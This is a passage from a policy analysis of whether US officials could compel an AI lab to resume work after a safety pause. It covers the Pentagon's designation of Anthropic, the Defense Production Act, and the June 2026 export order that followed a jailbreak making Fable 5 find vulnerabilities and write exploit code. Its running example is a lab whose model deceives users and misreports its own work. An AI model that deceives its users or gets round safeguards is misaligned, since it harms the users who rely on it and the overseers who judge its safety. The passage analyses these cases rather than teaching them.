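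The Pentagon had not finished its own removal of Claude when the 180 days ended on 1 September. There were reports in August that it had reversed the September deadline for contractors. Even if it had, its lawyers kept defending the designation, so it had not given up the ban. After the September ruling, the National Law Review advised contractors that the government could still require them to stop using Claude in federal work.

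Michael's own conduct was similarly mixed. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum calling it a threat, and two days later told the company that a deal was close. Lin took this as a sign that the stated reason was a pretext. It also suggests that the department's hostility would have ended if Anthropic had accepted the terms, as is usual when officials press a company for a concession.

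### Does the case predict the response to a pause?

An argument from Anthropic's treatment to a pause would need four premises:

1. The government punished Anthropic for a refusal that the company justified partly on safety grounds.
2. A company that pauses development is refusing in a similar way.
3. What angered officials about the first refusal would also anger them about the second.
4. The government would use the same means that it used or threatened in February 2026.

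If all four were true, the security agencies would probably punish a pause and might override it.

The first premise is mostly right, but the courts describe the trigger differently. The D.C. Circuit's April order called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin concluded that the public criticism had provoked the punishment and that officials would plausibly have made a quiet deal afterwards. If she is right, a lab that paused without arguing about it in public would be safer than Anthropic was. Staying quiet might be hard, because employees, investors and reporters would ask why the lab's newest model was late.

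The second premise is the weakest. Anthropic restricted two uses of a model already in service. It did not stop developing anything, and it announced Mythos about five weeks after the designation. A training pause at our lab would put no new limits on what the military already has. A closer comparison would be our lab restricting its current model so that it no longer helps choose targets. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, retraining the model to refuse those tasks could count as manipulation even if the lab did it because the model was lying to its users. A training pause would be hard to fit within that definition because it would not alter any product the department uses, although no court has considered the question.

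The third premise depends on what angered officials. Trump and Hegseth both complained that a company was trying to dictate how the military fights. Neither of their posts mentioned China or the pace of AI development, the likely grievances over a training pause. Officials might be just as angry about falling behind, but the Anthropic case is not evidence for that. It is much better evidence of how they would react to a service withdrawal, since the main fear in Michael's memorandum was that a supplier would switch the model off during an operation.

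The case bears on the fourth premise because it shows how much pressure the government was prepared to apply. The government went well beyond canceling a contract, announced a boycott that its lawyers could not defend, and accepted the loss of a model that its own officials said they needed. Any lab that depends on government contractors as customers has reason to take that seriously. Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, who had presented Biden's memorandum in 2024, told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarizes their brief. The brief concerned limits on use, but the same fear of designation could discourage a lab from pausing.

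The dispute counts against the premise that the Pentagon would compel an unwilling AI company to cooperate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but did not, even though Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. He replaced Anthropic instead. By the end of February the Pentagon had classified deals with xAI and OpenAI and was in talks with Google. Waiting a few months for a substitute was less trouble than forcing Anthropic to rework its model, and it avoided a court fight over whether the Act allowed the government to do so.

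Officials would have the same choice if a single lab paused training, and less reason to hurry. But a substitute would not help in the first weeks after a lab suddenly withdrew its service. The president publicly threatened to make Anthropic comply only in that situation, and he never had to decide whether to carry out the threat because Anthropic offered to help with the transition.

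## Whether the law lets the government make a company resume

Hegseth never carried out his February threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so the courts have not had to decide whether the government can compel an AI company to do work it has refused. Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War to steer factories toward military production. Whether officials could use it to end a safety pause would depend on what they ordered. They could probably make a company keep selling an existing product, but they would have a much harder time making it build a new one it has decided not to build.

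### The powers in the Act

Title I of the Act (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code) authorizes the president to require companies to perform defense contracts ahead of all their other work. He can also make a company accept such a contract if he finds the company "capable of their performance". He must deem the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which leaves nearly all the judgment to him. Officials call a contract or order with this priority a rated order. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for access to our lab's current model, the lab would have to serve the military first whenever its servers were busy. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the priority power for defense purchases, including software.

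The same section lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for defense. Officials used the power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian buyers, and in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Presidents have otherwise used it so rarely that its limits are largely untested.

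The president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he also finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing "appreciable hardship". *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats these findings as a condition of using Title I at all, but the statute's wording requires them only for this kind of control. The president would need them to ration AI chips across the country, but probably not to give one lab an order about its own model.

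Title VII of the Act lets the president subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when he needs them to administer or enforce the Act. Biden relied on this power to demand information for his reporting rules. If a lab paused, officials would most likely use this power first. They could question the lab's researchers under oath and demand the test results that led it to pause. That would show them whether the lab's evidence was sound, but it would not restart any work.

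### Grounds for refusing an order

Commerce Department rules determine how companies must respond to a rated order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a company must normally accept every one, and it may not charge the government more or set different terms than it does for comparable customers. As long as it treats its customers alike, it may refuse if:

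- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- it does not supply the item or perform the service
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years

A company must also turn down an order if it cannot deliver by the date requested, but must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It normally has 15 working days to reply, or 10 if the order carries the highest rating. In some emergencies the government can demand an answer within six hours.

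All of these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the administration could remove any of them in a particular case. The company would then have to persuade a judge that the statute itself does not support the order.

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a frontier lab, but the prison term could deter its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk much heavier penalties for contempt. Charlie Bullock, who studies how the Act applies to AI, therefore thought a company in Anthropic's position would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to block the order.

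### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025. When Hegseth made his threat, the powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In early September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended them, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

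That law funds the government until 11 December 2026. The Act's extension probably ends the same day, because the neighboring extensions in a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft do. Trump was still using the Act in October, when CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that his administration had announced $150 million to boost gasoline and diesel production. That use of the Act provided money and did not compel anyone to work. In late November Congress had not agreed on a plan for the next deadline, although CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap appeared inevitable.

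If the Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They could arguably still place new rated orders under certain contracts that already carried a rating, so a lab with one of those contracts might receive an order during a lapse.

Congress may also narrow Title I. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would let the president use it only during a national emergency or disaster he had declared, or during a public health emergency. That limit would not restrict him much, since he decides when to declare a national emergency, and Trump declared one over energy in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

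### Same product or new product

Hegseth did not say publicly which power he meant to use against Anthropic. Rozenshtein, assuming it was Title I, argued that the law would treat two possible demands very differently. The Pentagon could demand the existing Claude without the contract terms that ruled out two uses, or it could require Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused.

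If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contract terms, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product with the same weights and abilities, and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

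Retraining looks much more like making a new product, and the Act does not clearly say whether the president can demand one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that he can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. Baker has support from the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims a vast power from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best reply is that Congress plainly wrote this statute to let presidents direct industry. It could also point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein concluded that a demand becomes harder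 to defend the further it gets from priority access to an existing product.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority the FBI wanted. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gives courts no independent power to compel production. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which does allow compulsion. Anthropic might also have claimed that its training choices are protected speech, and that retraining would make it express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers those choices.

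Other critics objected to the threat itself. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called it probably the most expansive AI regulation the US government had ever attempted, by an administration that had promised to regulate less. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The unanimous committee vote seven weeks later suggests that both parties still supported the Act, perhaps because Hegseth had not followed through on the threat.

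Rozenshtein, and later Judge Lin, saw a contradiction between calling Anthropic a supply chain risk and treating its technology as essential. The contradiction would have hurt the government in court, because a judge reviewing an order to supply Claude would have had the Pentagon's finding that Claude was dangerous to military systems. Lawfare reported that the administration seemed to have avoided the problem by dropping its Defense Production Act threat when it chose to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

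Officials could avoid the contradiction by never calling the paused lab a risk. They would still have to argue that the national defense requires a model that, according to its own maker, deceives people.

### Ordering continued access to the current model

If the lab in the running example withdrew its current model from the Pentagon alone, it would have almost no defense against a rated order. It would still be supplying the model to other customers, and a company that treats its customers differently loses the right to refuse.

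If the lab withdrew the model from everyone, it could argue that it no longer supplies the item. The Pentagon would answer that the lab sold the model recently and can plainly still run it. Under the two-year rule, a lab that kept using the model in-house would still have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had sold in the past two years.

The lab's best argument would be that a model that misreports its own work is not the product it offered, and that Trump's June memorandum requires military AI to be reliable. A judge would probably let the Pentagon decide whether the model is reliable enough to use, and the Pentagon may prefer a flawed tool to none during an operation. The Act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order, so the lab could not easily cite the risk of lawsuits. The government would probably win, at least for uses the lab had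 already allowed. Its victory would be less certain if it also demanded that the lab remove filters it had added in response to the deception.

### Ordering the lab to restart training

To compel training, the government would argue that the lab can do it, since it stopped by choice only a few days earlier, and that developing a frontier model counts as a service under the Act. It could add that national defense depends on the next generation of models as well as the current one.

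The lab would reply that a rated order puts one customer's order ahead of another's, and nobody has ordered its next model. It trains models for itself and sells access afterward, so it could refuse the order because it does not perform training runs as a service for anyone. Commerce could remove that reason for refusing, but the lab could then rely on Baker's argument that Congress never clearly gave the president power to demand new products. The lab's position would be stronger than Anthropic's would have been if the Pentagon had only wanted Anthropic's contract terms removed. The lab would probably win, although a wartime court might favor the government more.

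The lab would have a weaker free-speech argument than Anthropic, though, because it had planned to build this model and objects only to continuing before it understands the deception. The Apple case would also help the lab less, since Apple had never wanted to write the software.

Officials might try to get around the difficulty by ordering a result, such as a model that meets certain benchmarks by March. The lab could reply that it cannot deliver a safe model by then and offer a later date, as the rules require when a company cannot meet a deadline. If Commerce accepted that date, the lab could finish its investigation first, and the pause would continue under a government order.

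The government could more easily compel access to a finished model that a lab is holding back than make the lab resume training an unfinished one, because the finished model already exists. The lab could refuse if it used the model only in-house and had never sold access, but Commerce could remove that ground for refusal too. The government's most defensible order would require access on a secure government network, with no public release.

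### Redirecting the lab's computing power

The allocation power covers "facilities", which include data centers, so the government could order the lab to make its idle chips available for defense work. If the lab rented its chips, officials could place a rated order with the cloud provider without dealing with the lab.

The lab's objection would be strongest if the chips went toward a competitor's commercial training, because the link to defense would then be indirect. The lab could also argue that past allocations covered metals and medical goods in short supply. These arguments might limit the order, but they probably would not defeat it if the Pentagon had a genuine military need. Of the orders officials could give in response to a training pause, this one fits the Act best, but like the Action Plan's emergency computing agreements, it would not make the lab resume.

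### What the Supreme Court ruled in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike over wages. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. The Defense Production Act then included a power to take property, but Truman had not used its procedure, which the government called "much too cumbersome". Black also held that the president's authority as commander in chief did not let him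 take private property to keep production going at home. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, now more influential than Black's, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman was preserving defense programs that Congress had already approved, and only until Congress could act. An administration that feared losing its only leading model in a war could make a similar argument.

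A president who ordered a lab to resume would be in a stronger position than Truman in one respect, because he would cite a statute. Jackson's reasoning would support him if a court agreed that Title I covers the order. Otherwise he would have little legal basis left, since Truman's seizure failed even during a war. In 1953 Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property and settle labor disputes expire, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts, so the president could no longer use the Act to take a lab's model weights outright. One seizure law that Truman bypassed, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, remains in force, but it covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, and a general-purpose model is not among them.

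The 1952 steel dispute also differs from a safety pause because it was not about whether the work was dangerous. Truman could leave the mills' managers in place and tell them to carry on, whereas in a safety pause the people who know how to do the work are the ones who think it should stop.

### Researchers, judgment and time

Title I excludes "contracts of employment", so the government could order the lab to train a model but could not use Title I to order individual researchers to work on it. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would be another obstacle to forcing them to work. If the dozen people who understood the training run resigned, the lab could truthfully say that it could no longer carry out the order.

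Those who stayed would still have to make choices that an order cannot specify, such as which data to use, how to correct bad behavior, and when a strange test result is a reason to stop. A reluctant team could follow every instruction and still produce a poor model, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that the team had failed on purpose. Officials would also rely on that team to tell them whether the deception was getting worse.

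A legal challenge could take longer than the pause. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* very quickly, 55 days after Truman's order. Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on 9 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), and won temporary relief from Judge Lin in 17 days, but her final ruling took more than five months. If a judge blocked the order at the start of a planned six-week pause, our lab might finish its investigation before the government could win an appeal. If no judge blocked the order, the lab would have to resume training or risk prosecution while it waited for a ruling.

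For this reason, a weak legal claim can still be useful to the government. Baker observed that just having a possible power available can give officials enough leverage to get a result through consultation, and Rozenshtein thought Hegseth needed only a credible threat. A lab's executives would have to decide whether to risk prosecution before any court had ruled on what the Act allows.

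## When the government itself stopped a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer for almost three weeks. The order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that left the review of new models voluntary. No official is publicly known to have legally ordered an AI company to resume work.

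### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but accepted that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", by which he mainly meant hacking. Much of the order is about securing government networks and helping companies find and patch flaws in their software.

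He gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a way for the government to examine models before release. The NSA and other agencies were to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

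A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let officials review it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose which "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it next. The company sets its own planned release date, so a lab could hold a model back for longer without missing a deadline. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

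Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. That rules out using the review scheme as a license, but another clause preserves every department's existing legal authority, including Commerce's power to require export licenses.

### The draft Trump would not sign

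Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Pressure for some kind of review had grown since April, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urgently called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published by LatestLY.

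Under that draft, companies would have voluntarily given the government their most capable models 14 to 90 days before public release, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) described the period as at least 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

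Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China and that he disliked parts of the order. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE, Politico reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had opposed the draft and that OpenAI was said to support it. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gave another explanation, saying that several of the chief executives could not attend the ceremony. A separate draft, which would have created a self-regulatory organization for companies that build state-of-the-art models, also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator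 Stalls*.

The order he signed twelve days later cut the maximum review to 30 days. It also counted those days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which usually comes before its public release.

Trump therefore saw even a voluntary three-month review as a possible threat to the American lead. He would probably have objected more strongly to a joint six-month pause. But the draft would have invited every leading developer to wait, so his objection is weaker evidence of how he would view one lab that waited while its competitors carried on.

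### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

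Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

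The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

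Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company would need a license to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times.

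Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect at once, and the company said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. The programmer Willison (2026) published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* the log of a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute until his access ended at 9:59 p.m.

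Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the administration must have known that a total shutdown was Anthropic's only option, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026). If he is right, officials in effect chose to recall a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Reddie suggested that a total shutdown may also have helped Anthropic politically by making the disruption from the order visible to everybody.

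### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, the kind that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Anthropic argued that probably no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to the whole industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick to support the company.

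The case for the order is that Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters on top, so anyone who got past the filters completely would have had what Anthropic calls the best model in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, iTnews reported. An official who learned of a hole in the filters days after the launch could reasonably want to close access before assessing how serious it was, because nobody can undo a successful attack.

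That argument depends on the hole being serious, and the government has published no evidence that it was. The detailed tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Officials reportedly feared that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but those reports rely on anonymous sources, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautioned.

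The two sides were closer on principle than their dispute suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protections against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism, and Anthropic complained in June that the government had acted without a transparent process set out in law.

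### How access came back

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily, and its technical team went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce did not change its restrictions on Fable 5 that day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Officials seem to have worried more about unknown users than about the existence of a powerful model.

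Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. By then, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both sets extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is harder to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

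Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list was more specific:

- early access for the government to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
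- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other companies toward a shared voluntary standard

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The company announced them on the day it got its product back, though, so they were "voluntary" only in a loose sense. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. But Trump had said his review scheme would not require approval before release.

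Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on added ability. With an agreed scale, officials would have a stated reason for stopping one model and not another, which they lacked in June.

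### The legal basis

The government never released Lutnick's letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no period for public comment. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

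Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use by specified countries, including China and Russia, yet his order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

A harder problem for the government is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. Commerce has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein noted that in January the House had passed a bill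 to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered such access.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the regulations reach the opposite result in a similar case. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

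Rozenshtein suggested a narrower theory, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. On that theory, Commerce could justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The legal case for the order was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly, although it might have excluded some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the filters.

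No court is known to have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the relief a judge could have granted. In the published letter, Lutnick did not describe what foreign intelligence services could have done with the models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an analysis by outside lawyers in Just Security, found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic among the American developers.

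### Did officials hold back anyone else's model?

One article, *Fable's Return and Fallout* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models around the same time and that a "government-mandated preview" preceded their wider release in July. The article does not name the official who required the preview or any law behind it. The preview might have been an early version of Trump's voluntary review, which officials had until August to design, or a request that OpenAI felt it could not refuse three weeks after what happened to Anthropic.

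If the report is right, the government was worried about a class of models and not only about Anthropic. But Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. No other company is known to have received an order like Lutnick's.

### Would officials who stopped a model respect a company's pause?

The June order shows that officials care about more than speed. They took a leading American model off the market for 18 days, three weeks after the president refused to sign anything that might slow the industry down. If they accepted that loss to prevent misuse, they might accept a similar one at a company's request.

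Hostility toward Anthropic probably made officials quicker to act, but it does not fully explain the order. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta". But Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order, and lifted it after a technical fix. Bullock and Shanahan also agreed that relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had been improving when the letter arrived.

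The halt also disrupted the security agencies very little. Experts did not think it had affected the preview version of Mythos reportedly in use at the NSA. Those who lost access were mostly businesses and members of the public, who could switch to other American models. The agencies' calm about Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to losing a model that runs on their own classified networks.

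Holding back a finished model is the option open to our lab that most resembles what Commerce did. Sacks complained that Anthropic kept offering a model it should have fixed or withdrawn, and an official who agreed with him could hardly punish a company for voluntarily keeping a faulty model off the market. The resemblance would be strongest if the fault involved hacking. Our lab's worry is that its model deceives people, and it would have to persuade officials that this endangers national security.

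The order is much less informative about a training pause. Lutnick required a license to transfer Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could still train its next model, as long as its foreign researchers didn't use those two in the work. Reddie saw the episode as part of a policy shift from controlling AI models to controlling who may use them and for what. An official who thinks that way can want the most powerful models built quickly and still want to keep them from most of the world, and would have no reason to welcome a lab's decision not to build one.

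Commerce did accept something close to a use restriction, the kind of decision the Pentagon had punished in February. The new classifier made Fable 5 refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and it helped end the ban. The difference is whose work the limits affect. Our lab could expect a friendlier response if it tightened the filters on its public model and left the military's version alone, provided the deception did not affect that version too.

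A less comfortable reading is that officials were claiming the right to make these decisions themselves. In February they objected when Anthropic decided which military uses were acceptable, and in June they objected when it decided that its model was safe enough to sell. If this reading is right, they would tolerate a pause only while they agreed with it. The reading fits both disputes, but the evidence doesn't require it, because the disputes involved different departments and different laws.

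Even so, the power that Commerce used can restrict a company but not compel it, since an export license permits the company to provide a model to foreigners without requiring it to. Officials who wanted a paused lab to resume would need another law, the Defense Production Act.

They could still use export controls to press a paused lab, since Michael threatened to use them against any AI company that does not cooperate. A lab that has stopped training depends on income from its current model, and Lutnick showed that Commerce can cut off much of that income within hours by sending a letter. The threat would be odd, since carrying it out would halt more of the lab's work. The lab's lawyers would also have good arguments against it, but Anthropic had good arguments in June and still switched off its models the same evening.

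## What officials have said about a pause, 2023 to 2026

American officials have been arguing about a pause in AI development since 2023, nearly always in response to calls for every leading lab to stop. Their remarks sound hostile overall, but few concern a case like our lab's, where one company wants to stop alone because it has found a fault in its own model.

### Before September 2026

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, gave the first prominent refusal on 24 May 2023, two months after the open letter. Speaking at the GEOINT Symposium in St. Louis, a conference on intelligence from satellite images and maps, he said no to those who advocated "taking a knee for six months". Demarest reported him as saying that neither the public nor the private sector could risk a pause, although Sherman named only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.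 Sherman also said that the United States could use AI "correctly with our democratic values". He thought the military could be careful without slowing down, as Jake Sullivan would argue a year later.

Vice President JD Vance set the Trump administration's tone on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". A government can shift its emphasis this way without objecting when a lab holds back a dangerous model.

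In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance more directly whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. He did not dismiss the danger, though other officials later did. The two did not discuss whether a company might stop on its own.

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of his first order on reviewing new models, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

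Two and a half weeks later David Sacks, who had just left his post as the president's AI adviser, said on Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. He warned that too much regulation could make it lose the race (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", and four days later Dario Amodei called on leading labs to slow down together. Officials then had to respond to industry insiders, who were harder to dismiss than outside campaigners.

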